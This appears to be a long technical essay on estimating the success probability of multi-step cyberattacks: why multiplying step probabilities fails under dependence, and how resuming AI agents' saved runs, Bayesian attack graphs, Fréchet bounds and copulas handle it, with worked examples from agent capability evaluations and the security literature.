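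They give an example with two milestones and a hidden variable that is set at the start of an attack. With probability r, every attempt in the attack will succeed, and otherwise every attempt will fail. A prepared-start test of either milestone succeeds with probability r, so the product rule gives r² for the whole attack, but the true probability is r. With r = 0.1, the product rule gives 1 per cent when the true probability is 10 per cent.

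The running example also violates the requirement, since passing A1 raises the chance of success at B from 0.5 to 0.82. An evaluator could safely use 0.9 for both steps, because the agent can't do better than it does on a familiar target, whatever happened earlier. But the product would then be 0.81, almost twice the true value of 0.41.

Even if the requirement holds, the limit depends on what the agent loses when it fails. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalyse a four-milestone task from Phuong and colleagues, in which Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten runs at every milestone. They ask how many more attempts, each a single try at one milestone, an agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1 per cent, at 97.5 per cent confidence.

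If the success probability at every milestone is p, forty failures in a row have probability (1 − p)⁴⁰. This equals 2.5 per cent when p is about 0.088, so the results don't rule out a success rate that high. If a failure erases all progress, the agent needs four successes in a row, and such a run could begin at B − 3 places among B attempts. The probability of completing the task is therefore at most (B − 3) × p⁴, which at this success rate stays below 1 per cent for up to 169 attempts. A more exact calculation by computer raises this limit to 185.

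If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, any four successes are enough, however many failures come between them. The probability is then about 0.8 per cent for ten attempts and 1.2 per cent for eleven, so the same forty failures support the 1 per cent limit for only ten attempts. For small p, the risk grows roughly as B × p⁴ when failure erases all progress and as (B × p)⁴ / 24 when it erases none. Real attacks may lie in between, since an agent that loses its connection to an internal machine may still have the password that got it there.

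Neither limit holds if there is a hidden variable like the one in the example. Forty failures are compatible with r = 0.088, and the agent would then have an 8.8 per cent chance of completing all four milestones in its first four attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues acknowledge that attempts may have a common cause and that prepared-start tests do not check for this. They also cite earlier work on component testing, which found that if dependence can take any form, separate tests of the components support no stronger claim than tests of the whole system.

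### Resuming the agent's own successful runs

An evaluator can measure the right conditional probabilities by saving the state of each run that passes a step and continuing from there. Researchers who simulate rare events call this multilevel splitting. Hodgson, Johansen and Pollock (2021), in *Unbiased Simulation of Rare Events in Continuous Time*, trace it to a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris about particles passing through nuclear shielding. In one version, the evaluator starts the same number of runs, N, at every stage. Each run after the first stage continues from a state drawn at random, with replacement, from those that passed the previous stage. If Nᵢ runs pass stage i, the estimate is

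(N₁ / N) × (N₂ / N) × … × (Nₘ / N)

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the whole procedure equals the true probability.

In the running example, 1,000 attempts at A1 on different targets produce about 450 saved states on familiar targets and 50 on unfamiliar ones. If the evaluator draws 1,000 starting points from these states, about 900 are on familiar targets. B succeeds from 810 of those and from 10 of the other 100, which gives the correct 0.82. The evaluator doesn't need to know which targets are familiar, or even that there are two kinds.

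The saved states must be drawn from all successful runs, not one from each target with a success. If the agent has ten tries at A1 on each target, it will succeed at least once on nearly every familiar target and on 65 per cent of the unfamiliar ones. Continuing from one saved state per target would therefore include far too many unfamiliar targets and give B a success rate of about 0.58.

The saved state has to include everything that could affect the later steps. For an attack, this means the condition of the network and any alarms, and the agent's conversation, notes and remaining budget. Højmark and colleagues saved the full text of each run and the number of messages the agent had left. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), which describes training agents to operate a computer, shows that this is also feasible with a graphical interface. Its system saves the workspace and the agent's context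 whenever the agent passes a milestone, and later attempts resume from that point. It does this to collect successful examples for training, so an evaluator would need to add the random draws and count the failures.

If saving the agent's context is impractical, evaluators can pair tests from prepared starting points with complete attempts on the same targets. This still captures differences between targets, but not differences between runs.

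Resuming works poorly when few runs pass a step. In the task that was so difficult for GPT-3.5, all 100 attempts at the second milestone continued from the same seven solutions, so they gave much less information than 100 separate runs would. The estimate is unbiased, but a single set of seven may be unusually good or bad. If no run passes the first step, the estimate is zero, and the evaluator has to use prepared starts to learn anything about later steps.

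## How does a Bayesian attack graph represent steps that share a skill?

The chain rule gives the right answer for a single sequence of steps, but most attack trees contain several routes, and the chance of success at a later step may depend on which route the attacker took. A Bayesian network records these conditional probabilities in a diagram with a node for each uncertain outcome and arrows from each outcome to those whose probabilities it directly affects. A node's parents are the nodes with arrows leading to it. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' outcomes, so a node without parents needs only its marginal probability.

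As long as the arrows never form a loop, multiplying one entry from each table gives the probability of a complete set of outcomes:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ given its parents) × … × P(Xₙ given its parents)

This factorisation is the chain rule with the irrelevant conditions removed. In the running example, the leaves A1, A2, B and C have no parents. Entry has the parents A1 and A2, and the root has the parents Entry, B and C. Summing the probabilities of all combinations in which the attacker reaches the root gives 0.195, the same as the product rule. A1 and B have no arrow between them and no common parent, so they are independent in the network.

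AND and OR nodes become tables that contain only zeros and ones:

| A1 | A2 | P(A1 OR A2) | P(A1 AND A2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | 0 | 0 |
| Fails | Succeeds | 1 | 0 |
| Succeeds | Fails | 1 | 0 |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | 1 | 1 |

Each additional parent doubles the number of rows in a node's table, so a node with ten parents has 1,024 rows. A computer can fill in the table for an AND or OR node by rule, but other nodes may need a separate estimate for every row.

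### Attack graphs with probabilities

An attack graph shows the states an attacker can reach, such as control of a particular machine, and the exploits that lead from one state to another. Its paths can split and merge again, unlike the branches of a tree. Software can generate the graph from a network scan. A Bayesian attack graph adds a probability table to each node.

*Dynamic Security Risk Management Using Bayesian Attack Graphs*, by Poolsappasit, Dewri and Ray, gives a small example with complete tables. A remote attacker targets a file server with probability 0.7. If the attacker targets the server, they can exploit weakness X with probability 0.85 and weakness Y with probability 0.70. Exploiting Y always gives full control of the server, while exploiting X gives full control with probability 0.65. If there is an attack, the probability of full control is therefore 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.85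 × 0.65 = 0.866. Multiplying this by the 0.7 probability of an attack gives an overall probability of 0.606.

The marginal probabilities of exploiting X and Y are 0.595 and 0.49. Treating the two exploits as independent gives 1 − (1 − 0.595 × 0.65) × (1 − 0.49) = 0.687, which is too high because both exploits fail whenever there is no attack. The network avoids this error by making the attacker's presence a common parent of X and Y.

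A Bayesian network can also update its probabilities when someone observes an outcome. If the administrator finds that an attacker has full control, the probability that the attacker exploited Y rises from 0.49 to 0.49 / 0.606 = 0.81. For several observations, however, Poolsappasit and colleagues multiply the marginal probabilities of the observed events, which they describe as "mutually independent". If the administrator finds that an attacker has exploited both X and Y, their formula gives the probability that there is an attacker as 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.70 / (0.595 × 0.49), or 1.43, which is impossible. The correct denominator is the joint probability of the two observations, 0.4165, and the answer is 1. A network that represents dependence correctly can still give wrong answers if the analyst uses the product rule to update it.

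### Exploits that make other exploits easier

According to Kordy and colleagues, Qin and Lee were among the first to apply Bayesian networks to security, when they proposed a method for converting attack trees into Bayesian networks in 2004. Early probabilistic attack graphs still treated exploits as independent unless the graph connected them. *Measuring Network Security Using Dynamic Bayesian Network* (Frigault, Wang and colleagues, 2008) objects that exploiting a vulnerability once may make it easier to exploit again elsewhere, even if no path in the graph links the two attempts. Frigault and Wang had just proposed a model that represents this effect with conditional probabilities.

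In the simplest cases that Frigault (2010) works through in *Measuring Network Security Using Bayesian Network-Based Attack Graphs*, exploits e1 and e2 each succeed with probability 0.3, and a final exploit succeeds with probability 0.4. The attack succeeds with probability 0.036 if the attacker needs both e1 and e2 before the final exploit, and 0.204 if either is enough.

Suppose the attacker learns something from succeeding at e1 that raises the probability of e2 to 0.5. An attack that needs both exploits then succeeds with probability 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.06. The probability for an attack that needs only one of them stays at 0.204, because e1 helps with e2 only if e1 succeeds, and the attacker then no longer needs e2.

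Dependence accounts for only part of the increase from 0.036 to 0.06, because the marginal probability of e2 has also risen, from 0.3 to 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.36. With this new value, the product rule gives 0.043 for the attack that needs both exploits, so the remaining 0.017 comes from dependence. For the attack that needs only one, the product rule gives 0.221. As with a shared skill, the product rule's result is too low when the attack needs both exploits and too high when it needs only one.

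In a larger case that resembles the running example, the attacker needs A or B, then C and D. If success at A raises the probability of D from 0.4 to 0.8, the probability of the whole attack rises from 0.0816 to 0.1296. Here too, part of the increase occurs because D is easier on average.

In these cases, an arrow from one exploit to another represents carry-over. Frigault and colleagues also link copies of the network for successive periods, so the probabilities can change when someone publishes exploit code or a patch. In one version, an exploit that succeeds in one period is certain to succeed in the next.

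### A tree and a separate network

Most of these methods turn the whole attack graph into a Bayesian network, but Kordy and colleagues keep their attack–defence tree separate from the network. The tree determines which combinations of actions make the attack succeed, and a Bayesian network of the basic actions gives the probability of each combination. Adding up the probabilities of the successful combinations gives the end-to-end probability.

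In the example that includes the anti-virus program, an attacker wants to infect a computer. The virus has to arrive by email or on a USB stick, someone has to run it, and the anti-virus program must not be working. The attacker has a 0.3 probability of replacing the anti-virus program with a fake one. If the attacker does, the email succeeds with probability 0.9 and the USB stick with probability 0.4. Otherwise, each succeeds with probability 0.5. The probability that someone runs the virus is 0.9 if it arrives both ways, 0.2 if only by email and 0.8 if only on the stick.

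With a fake anti-virus program, the virus arrives and runs with probability 0.36 × 0.9 + 0.54 × 0.2 + 0.04 × 0.8 = 0.464. Without one, the probability is 0.25 × (0.9 + 0.2 + 0.8) = 0.475, but the real program stops the attack 54 per cent of the time, which reduces it to 0.219. The end-to-end probability is 0.3 × 0.464 + 0.7 × 0.219 = 0.292.

Multiplying the marginal probabilities gives 0.303, which is close to the correct probability only because two larger errors nearly cancel out. The product rule underestimates the probability that the virus arrives and runs (0.392 instead of 0.472) and overestimates the probability that the anti-virus program fails to stop it (0.773 instead of 0.622). An analyst who corrected only the anti-virus figure would get 0.244, which is less accurate than 0.303.

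The separate network is smaller because it leaves out the intermediate goals. An analyst can also change the dependence between actions without redrawing the tree. But in Kordy and colleagues' definition, every node of the network is an action in the tree. A skill is not an action, so the analyst would have to extend the definition or represent the skill indirectly through arrows between the actions that use it.

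### Overlapping paths and shared skill

A Bayesian attack graph accounts for a step that several paths share by representing it as a single node. *Aggregating vulnerability metrics in enterprise networks using attack graphs* (Homer, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of an attacker who must complete one exploit before trying any of five others, each of which is enough to reach the goal. Each of the six exploits succeeds with probability 0.5, so the attacker reaches the goal with probability 0.5 × (1 − 0.5⁵) = 0.48. Treating the five paths as independent would give 1 − 0.75⁵ = 0.76. The single node avoids this error, which is called the repeated-leaf problem.

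The factor 1 − 0.5⁵, or 0.97, still assumes that the five later exploits are independent. If all five target the same program, an attacker who doesn't understand that program may fail at every one. The paths in the graph don't represent this dependence, and the tables are usually filled in with the product rules, which assume independence.

In *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs*, Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues (2015) explicitly assume that exploiting a vulnerability on one machine does not change the probability of exploiting the same or a similar one on another. They also assume that an attacker does not improve during the attack. Their model either leaves out attackers' capabilities or supposes that all attackers have the same skills and preferences. They call these assumptions common in the literature and suggest that the model could be extended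 to include capabilities and dependence between types of vulnerability.

Even under these assumptions, the states in the graph can be strongly correlated. In the running example, nobody controls the internal machine without first getting in, so those two states are dependent. But B still succeeds in half of the attacks that reach it, as the product rule assumes. A correlation between states therefore doesn't show that the model includes a shared skill.

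Homer and colleagues noticed that their model was missing the dependence between vulnerabilities in the same application when they analysed servers in a department at Kansas State University. One server had 67 vulnerabilities in four applications, 62 of them in Firefox, and a calculated probability of compromise of 0.99. Another had only four vulnerabilities in two applications, but its calculated probability was still 0.89. The system administrator pointed out that ten vulnerabilities in one application are less dangerous than ten in different applications, since an attacker who lacks the skill to exploit that application gains little from more vulnerabilities in it.

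The same omission causes the model to underestimate the probability of success when an attacker has to exploit one vulnerability on two machines in turn. If the probability is 0.6 for each machine, the model multiplies 0.6 by 0.6 to get 0.36. Homer and colleagues argue that the result should be close to 0.6, because an attacker who succeeds on the first machine will very probably succeed on the second.

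They therefore added a node for each group of vulnerabilities in the same application, representing whether the attacker can exploit that application. The exploits in a group then either all work or all fail. With these nodes, the probabilities for the two servers became 0.98 and 0.73, a larger gap that agreed better with the administrators' judgement. No attack records were available to check either figure. The administrators chose not to patch most of the vulnerabilities because users rarely ran the affected programs on those servers, whereas the model used a probability of 0.8 that a user would launch them.

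In the running example, such a node above A1 and B would mean that both succeed in half of the attacks and both fail in the rest. The end-to-end probability would be 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. That is too high if the agent sometimes fails on familiar software and sometimes succeeds on unfamiliar software.

### A skill node in the running example

A more flexible skill node changes the steps' success probabilities without determining their outcomes. It can have two equally likely states, favourable and unfavourable, for the two kinds of target in the running example. Arrows run from it to A1 and B, but not to A2 or C. A1 and B then have the same table, with a success probability of 0.9 in the favourable state and 0.1 in the unfavourable one.

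Before the attack, the network gives the end-to-end probability of 0.262 calculated earlier. Suppose the defender then sees A1 succeed. By Bayes' rule,

P(favourable given A1) = 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

If A1 succeeds, the probability of success at B rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The attacker is already in, so the root probability is 0.82 × 0.6 = 0.492. If A1 fails, the probability of the favourable state drops to 0.1, and the probability of success at B drops to 0.18. The attacker then needs the leaked password to work, followed by B and C, so the root probability is 0.3 × 0.18 × 0.6 ≈ 0.032. Since A1 succeeds half the time, the two results average 0.262, which is the root probability before A1's outcome is known.

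The next table adds two other observations and compares the results with those from a network that has no skill node.

| What the defender knows | Favourable state | B succeeds | Root, with skill node | Root, without skill node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.262 | 0.195 |
| A1 succeeded | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.492 | 0.3 |
| A1 failed | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.032 | 0.09 |
| The attacker got in, route unknown | 0.715 | 0.672 | 0.403 | 0.3 |
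| A1 failed, but the password worked | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.108 | 0.3 |

The skill node makes the root probability depend on how the attacker got in. A defender who learns that an intruder tried the exploit, failed and then used a leaked password should lower the estimate from 0.403 to 0.108. Without the node, the probability is 0.3 for every route.

In practice, the defender may see only an alarm, which the analyst can add to the network as a node with A1 as its parent. Suppose the alarm sounds in 80 per cent of attacks in which A1 succeeds and in 20 per cent of those in which A1 fails. When it sounds, A1 has succeeded with probability 0.8, so the root probability is 0.8 × 0.492 + 0.2 × 0.032 = 0.40.

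### An objection to modelling capability

Some models, such as Poolsappasit and colleagues', let the administrator choose a probability for the node where all attacks start, to reflect beliefs about the attacker's ability or intentions. Muñoz-González and colleagues object that this number is a subjective average over very different attackers. They also show that it affects how the network responds to evidence. In their example, the starting node has a probability of 0.7, and the defender discovers that the attacker has reached a certain state. The probabilities of all the other states rise, including one that is not on any path to the discovered state. They consider that increase misleading, because there is no new evidence that the attacker went toward that state or is better at reaching it.

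A starting probability of 0.7 means that the attacker reaches nothing in 30 per cent of cases. The discovery rules out those cases, so the probability of the unrelated state rises to the value it would have had if the attack had been certain from the start. This rise has little to do with skill. After one success the starting node is certain, and further successes don't change its probability.

A skill node behaves differently, because an attacker can succeed at A1 in either state. Success at A1 raises the probability of the favourable state to 0.9, and success at B as well raises it to 0.988. Success at A1 therefore also raises the probability of B before anyone has seen the attacker try it, which is the kind of effect Muñoz-González and colleagues criticize. This increase is justified if A1 and B draw on the same skill, but not if the analyst has merely connected the node to every step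 in the graph.

They also recommend giving each initial path its own copy of the starting node, which breaks some of the loops formed by paths that split and merge. This is harmless if the starting node has a probability of 1. But if A1 and B each had a separate copy of a skill node, their skill states would be independent and the end-to-end probability would go back to 0.195.

### Direct arrows and common parents

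The analyst could replace the skill node with an arrow from A1 to B, giving B a success probability of 0.82 after a success at A1 and 0.18 after a failure. All the probabilities for B and the root in the previous table would stay the same. With only two steps, the analyst therefore cannot tell a shared skill from carry-over by observing complete attacks.

The two networks give different probabilities for B when an evaluator completes A1 for the agent. If the arrow from A1 to B represents carry-over, the agent benefits from the completed step and passes B with probability 0.82. If a shared skill explains the correlation, the evaluator's help is no evidence of the agent's skill, so the probability of B stays at 0.5, as in the prepared-start test of the running example.

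Replacing the skill node with arrows between steps also becomes harder as the number of steps grows. If ten steps all draw on the two-state skill, the network needs one probability for the skill and two for each step, or 21 in total. Without a skill node, a general table for the ten steps needs 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023. The analyst could use fewer probabilities by drawing arrows only from each step to the next, with the same 0.82 and 0.18 throughout. But this gives 0.5 × 0.82⁹ = 0.084 for ten successes in a row, about half the correct 0.174. The estimate is too low because each step depends only on the one before it, whereas with a shared skill all earlier successes are evidence that the target is easy.

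### Common causes in fault trees

Fault-tree analysts have a similar problem with components that fail together. They can add the common cause as an extra leaf under each component it affects. A component then fails if the common cause occurs or if a cause specific to that component occurs. In an attack tree, the equivalent leaf is an event that makes several steps succeed, such as obtaining a password that works on many machines.

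This model matches the skill node for A1 and B if the common event occurs with probability 0.39 and each step otherwise succeeds independently with probability 0.18. Each step then succeeds half the time, and both succeed with probability 0.39 + 0.61 × 0.18² = 0.41. The end-to-end probability is again 0.262. Hardware engineers describe joint failures with a β-factor, which here is 0.39 / 0.5, or 0.78. Homer and colleagues' extra node corresponds to a β of 1.

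The two models give very different probabilities for longer attacks. The probability that ten steps all succeed is 0.39 with a common event, because the event guarantees success at every step, but 0.174 with the skill node, because each step can fail even in the favourable state. A common event is the better model for a password or a working exploit that the attacker can reuse unchanged, while a skill node is usually better for an ability that helps with each step but leaves new work to do.

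### Cycles and computation

Attack graphs often contain cycles, because an attacker who controls one machine may be able to attack a second and then return to the first. Bayesian networks can't have cycles, since the factorisation would then make a node's probability depend on itself. Poolsappasit and colleagues ignore such cycles, arguing that returning to a state gives the attacker nothing new. This assumes that attackers never lose access, which Muñoz-González and colleagues consider reasonable in most cases but not all. The assumption fails, for example, if the defender notices a step and shuts the attacker out.

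An analyst can also unfold a cycle by copying each node for every path that reaches it without repeating a step, but the unfolded graph can be exponentially larger. Homer and colleagues calculate the same probabilities by tracing the paths without building the whole unfolded graph. To handle an exploit that several paths use, the researchers fix its outcome, multiply the remaining probabilities and average over the possible outcomes. The calculation for a shared skill has the same form, with the skill state in place of the exploit's outcome.

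Exact calculation is NP-hard in general. Muñoz-González and colleagues note that a complete table of joint probabilities for 40 nodes would need 8,192 gigabytes. Variable elimination avoids building the full table by summing over one node at a time and keeping only the intermediate tables it needs. In Kordy and colleagues' example, this reduces the bound on the size of the calculation from 2¹¹ to 2⁵ and the running time from 3.4 seconds to 0.03 seconds.

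Muñoz-González and colleagues recommend the junction tree algorithm, which arranges the nodes in overlapping groups and reuses intermediate results to find the probabilities of all nodes together. On random graphs with 130 nodes and at most two parents per node, it took less than a second on average, compared with almost 1,000 seconds for variable elimination. The comparison favours the junction tree because variable elimination restarted for every node and processed the others in random order. The junction tree algorithm also handled graphs of up to 1,000 nodes when they consisted of small, loosely connected clusters.

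A skill node can connect all of these clusters, but it need not make the calculation much harder. The analyst can fix the skill in its favourable state, run the algorithm on the original graph, repeat this for the unfavourable state and average the results. This takes twice as long as a single run. The number of runs grows quickly with the number of skills, so five skills with three levels each require 243 runs.

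Simulation is an approximate alternative for large graphs or skills that vary continuously. The computer draws a skill level, draws the outcome of each step at that level and records whether the attack reaches the root. With 10,000 simulated attacks, the estimate of 0.262 would have a standard error of about 0.004. Estimating the probability of a much rarer attack takes many more simulations. So does updating on an unlikely observation, because most simulated attacks won't match the observation.

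### Where the conditional probabilities come from

The hardest part is finding the numbers for the tables. Attack-graph researchers usually take them from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a public standard that rates the severity of each vulnerability from 0 to 10. Frigault and colleagues divide the base score by 10. Muñoz-González and colleagues object that this score measures a vulnerability's impact rather than the chance of exploiting it. They prefer the part of the score that rates how easy the vulnerability is to exploit, but they use it only because they lack a better indicator.

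The choice of conversion makes a large difference to the probability. Suppose an attacker can reach a vulnerability over the internet without logging in, but exploiting it is highly complex. Doing so would completely compromise the system's integrity and availability but not its confidentiality. Dividing the base score by 10 gives 0.71. Poolsappasit and colleagues' formula multiplies three of the ratings that make up the score and gives 0.49. Homer and colleagues use only the complexity rating and assign 0.2. If an attack required three such exploits and they were independent, its probability would be 0.36, 0.12 or 0.008, respectively.

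None of these conversions measures dependence, because CVSS rates each vulnerability separately. Frigault adjusts the ratings by rule when an earlier exploit has already given the attacker the necessary access or knowledge, and lets the user choose some adjustments. Frigault acknowledges that there was no standard for judging the model's accuracy, and instead checks that it behaves sensibly, for example that adding another path makes a network less secure.

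An evaluator testing an AI agent can replace the CVSS ratings with measured success rates. But testing A1 and B separately gives only two numbers, and the skill node needs five: the probability of the favourable state and the success rate of each step in each of the two states. In the next table, the two states are equally likely, both steps have the same pair of success rates, and every row has the correct averages for A1 and B.

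| Success rate in favourable state | Success rate in unfavourable state | A1 and B both succeed | End-to-end probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.195 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.212 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.262 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

An unjustified skill node can do as much harm as a missing one. If the steps are independent, as in the first row, but the analyst uses the third row, the end-to-end estimate is about a third too high. After seeing A1 succeed, the analyst would raise that estimate to 0.492, when the correct figure is 0.3.

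## What can copulas and bounds say when the dependence is unknown?

Separate tests of A1 and B don't reveal how often both succeed, but they do limit it. Both steps can't succeed more often than either does alone. And at least one of them fails in no more attacks than their two failure rates add up to, so both must succeed in the rest. For n steps,

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all succeed) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

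The Fréchet bounds, or dependence bounds, limit the probability that an attack passes every step when only the success probability of each step is known. This probability reaches the lower bound if the steps' failures overlap as little as possible, and the upper bound if every attack that passes the hardest step also passes all the others. Without further information, no narrower range is guaranteed to contain the true probability.

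| Steps | Lower bound | Product rule | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five at 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.951 | 0.99 |
| Two at 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Ten at 0.5 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| Two at 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

The bounds are close together when the steps nearly always succeed, but when the steps rarely succeed, the upper bound can be a hundred times the product.

### Bounds for the running example

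Let x be the joint probability of A1 and B, and suppose that A2 and C are independent of everything else. The attacker can pass entry and B in two ways. Either A1 and B both succeed, with probability x, or A1 fails but the password and B work, with probability 0.3 × (0.5 − x). Adding these and multiplying by 0.6 for C gives

P(root) = 0.6 × (x + 0.3 × (0.5 − x)) = 0.09 + 0.42x

Since x lies between 0 and 0.5, the root probability lies between 0.09 and 0.30. The product rule assumes x = 0.25, which gives a root probability of 0.195. With the two kinds of target, x is 0.41 and the root probability is 0.262. If the evaluator can rule out negative dependence, for instance because both steps rely on the same skill, x is at least 0.25 and the range narrows to 0.195–0.30.

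The range is much wider if any leaf may depend on any other. An OR node's probability is at least the largest of its children's probabilities and at most their sum, so entry succeeds with probability 0.5 to 0.8. The root probability then lies between 0 and 0.5. It is 0 if the attacker only gets into networks where B fails, and 0.5 if B succeeds exactly where A1 does and C succeeds in all of those attacks. This range is too wide to be a good estimate, but it is enough to show that the attack fails at least half the time.

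Measuring one pair of steps helps. If paired tests show that x is 0.41, and A2 is independent of A1 and B, the attacker passes entry and B with probability 0.437. If we know nothing about how C depends on the rest, the root probability lies between 0.037 and 0.437.

The bounds apply to marginal probabilities, meaning each step's success rate across all attacks, and a rate measured from prepared starts may be different. Suppose entry succeeds half the time and B succeeds in 10 per cent of tests from a prepared foothold, but an agent that gets in by itself always picks up the password it needs for B. Both steps then succeed in half of all attacks, five times the upper bound of 0.1 calculated from the test rates. Where an earlier step can help a later one in this way, only the success rate of the first step is a safe upper limit.

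### Bounds with a partly known correlation

An evaluator with a rough estimate of the correlation ρ between two outcomes can use the identity given at the beginning to calculate a joint probability, but not every ρ between −1 and 1 is possible. For steps with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2, Miralles-Dolz and colleagues point out that ρ = −1 would give a joint probability of −0.123. The Fréchet bounds limit ρ to between −0.327 and 0.763 for this pair. For steps with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the highest possible correlation is only 0.11, so a coefficient that looks negligible can mean that the harder step never succeeds without the easier one.

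Miralles-Dolz and colleagues build an AND operator that uses the identity when ρ is possible for the two probabilities and the nearest Fréchet bound when it is not. The result never falls as either probability or ρ rises, so an analyst can enter the lowest values to get a lower limit and the highest to get an upper one. If one event has a probability between 0.2 and 0.3, the other between 0.45 and 0.5, and ρ is between −0.2 and 0.4, the joint probability is between 0.050 and 0.242.

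They apply the operator to a fault tree for a pressure tank, using a narrow range of failure probabilities for each component. If all failures are independent, the tank's failure probability is between 3.0 and 4.1 in 100,000. With no assumptions about dependence, it is between 2.5 and 19 in 100,000. In a second version, some components have a distribution of possible failure probabilities, and they ask whether the tank meets a limit of 1 in 10,000. The probability that it does is at least 0.969 under independence, but could be anything from 0 to 1 if the dependence is unknown.

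### Sklar's theorem

Bounds give a range, while a copula selects one value within it. A copula is the joint distribution function of several variables that are each uniform between 0 and 1. Sklar's theorem, from 1959, states that any joint distribution function F with marginal distribution functions F₁ to Fₙ has the form

F(x₁, …, xₙ) = C(F₁(x₁), …, Fₙ(xₙ))

for some copula C. Conversely, any copula combined with any marginals gives a valid joint distribution, so an analyst can choose the marginal probabilities first and the dependence afterwards.

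We can give each step of an attack a hidden number, uniform between 0 and 1, and let the step succeed if that number is at most the step's success probability. The probability that all steps succeed is then C(p₁, …, pₙ), where C is the copula of the hidden numbers. This reduces to the product rule if the numbers are independent and to the upper Fréchet bound if all steps share one number.

### The Gaussian copula

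The Gaussian copula uses hidden normal variables instead, and a step succeeds if its variable is above a threshold. The analyst sets each threshold so that the step succeeds with the right marginal probability. If every pair of hidden variables has the same correlation ρ, and ρ is not negative, we can write

Zⱼ = √ρ × S + √(1 − ρ) × Eⱼ

where S and all the Eⱼ are independent standard normal variables. S is common to all the steps and plays the same part as the skill node in a Bayesian network, except that it varies continuously.

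A step with a success probability of 0.5 has its threshold at zero. To find how often two such steps both succeed, write Z₂ as ρ × Z₁ + √(1 − ρ²) × W, with W independent of Z₁. The point (Z₁, W) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. Z₁ and Z₂ are both positive if that direction falls within a wedge with an angle of π/2 + arcsin(ρ). Dividing by the full circle, 2π, gives

P(A1 and B) = 1/4 + arcsin(ρ) / (2π)

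| Correlation of hidden variables | A1 and B both succeed | Correlation of outcomes | End-to-end probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −1 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.195 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| 0.844 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.262 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.30 |

The second and fourth rows match the product rule and the two kinds of target. The outcomes are less strongly correlated than the hidden variables, and the two correlations are easy to confuse. An analyst who measured an outcome correlation of 0.64 and entered it as the hidden correlation would get 0.241 for the root instead of 0.262.

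When ρ = 0.5 and each of n steps has a success probability of 0.5, the probability that all of them succeed is 1/(n + 1), or 0.091 for ten steps. Each Zⱼ is then proportional to S + Eⱼ, so all the steps succeed if S is larger than all n values −Eⱼ. These n values and S are n + 1 independent draws from the same distribution, so S has a 1/(n + 1) chance of being the largest. The model is identical here to the one in which the success probability varies uniformly between targets, because at a fixed S each step succeeds with probability Φ(S), where Φ is the normal distribution function, and Φ(S) is uniform between 0 and 1.

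### Yes/no outcomes don't identify the copula

Only one copula fits the joint distribution of continuous variables, but many can fit that of yes/no outcomes. The distribution function of a yes/no outcome has jumps, and *A Sklar-Type Decomposition for Positive Binary Distributions and a Gibbs Interpretation* (2026) explains that the data then determine the copula only at the values on either side of those jumps. For two steps, the only informative value is C(p_A, p_B), which is the joint probability itself.

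Genest and Neslehova (2007), in *A Primer on Copulas for Count Data*, measure how much this leaves open using Kendall's τ, the probability that both variables rank two random draws in the same order minus the probability that they rank them in opposite orders. By their formula, the copulas compatible with A1 and B at x = 0.41 have τ anywhere from −0.33 to 0.97. For any two yes/no outcomes, the range of τ is at least 1 wide, out of a possible 2.

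*Identifiability and inference for copula-based semiparametric models for random vectors* (2023) shows that sufficiently flexible copula families can all reproduce the same joint probability of two yes/no outcomes. The choice of family doesn't affect the root of the running example, since the formula 0.09 + 0.42x depends only on x, but it matters once the analyst uses the fitted copula for steps with other success probabilities.

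Take the Clayton copula, which for two steps is

C(u, v) = (u^(−θ) + v^(−θ) − 1)^(−1/θ), with θ > 0

With θ = 1, two steps at 0.5 both succeed with probability 1/3, as in the Gaussian copula with ρ = 0.5. The two also agree for any number of steps at 0.5, since the Clayton copula gives 1/(n + 1) as well. An analyst can also apply the Clayton copula to the failures instead of the successes, and the results at 0.5 are again the same. Even an endless log of attacks made up of such steps would fit all three models equally well. Now keep each copula fixed and lower the success probability of both steps, as an analyst might do to extrapolate to better-defended targets:

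| Success probability of each step | Product rule | Clayton, applied to failures | Gaussian | Clayton, applied to successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.018 | 0.032 | 0.053 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0013 | 0.0050 |

In the last row, the highest estimate is about 25 times the lowest. The difference comes from tail dependence, the tendency of extreme values of the hidden variables to occur together. Under the last model, an attacker who passes one very hard step passes the next about half the time, however hard the steps become. Under the Gaussian copula, that chance falls towards zero as the steps get harder. According to *Modeling the Interdependent Coupling of Safety and Security* (Li, Liu and Li, 2025), the Clayton copula has tail dependence at the low end, the Gumbel copula at the high end and the t-copula at both, while the Gaussian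 and Frank copulas have little or none.

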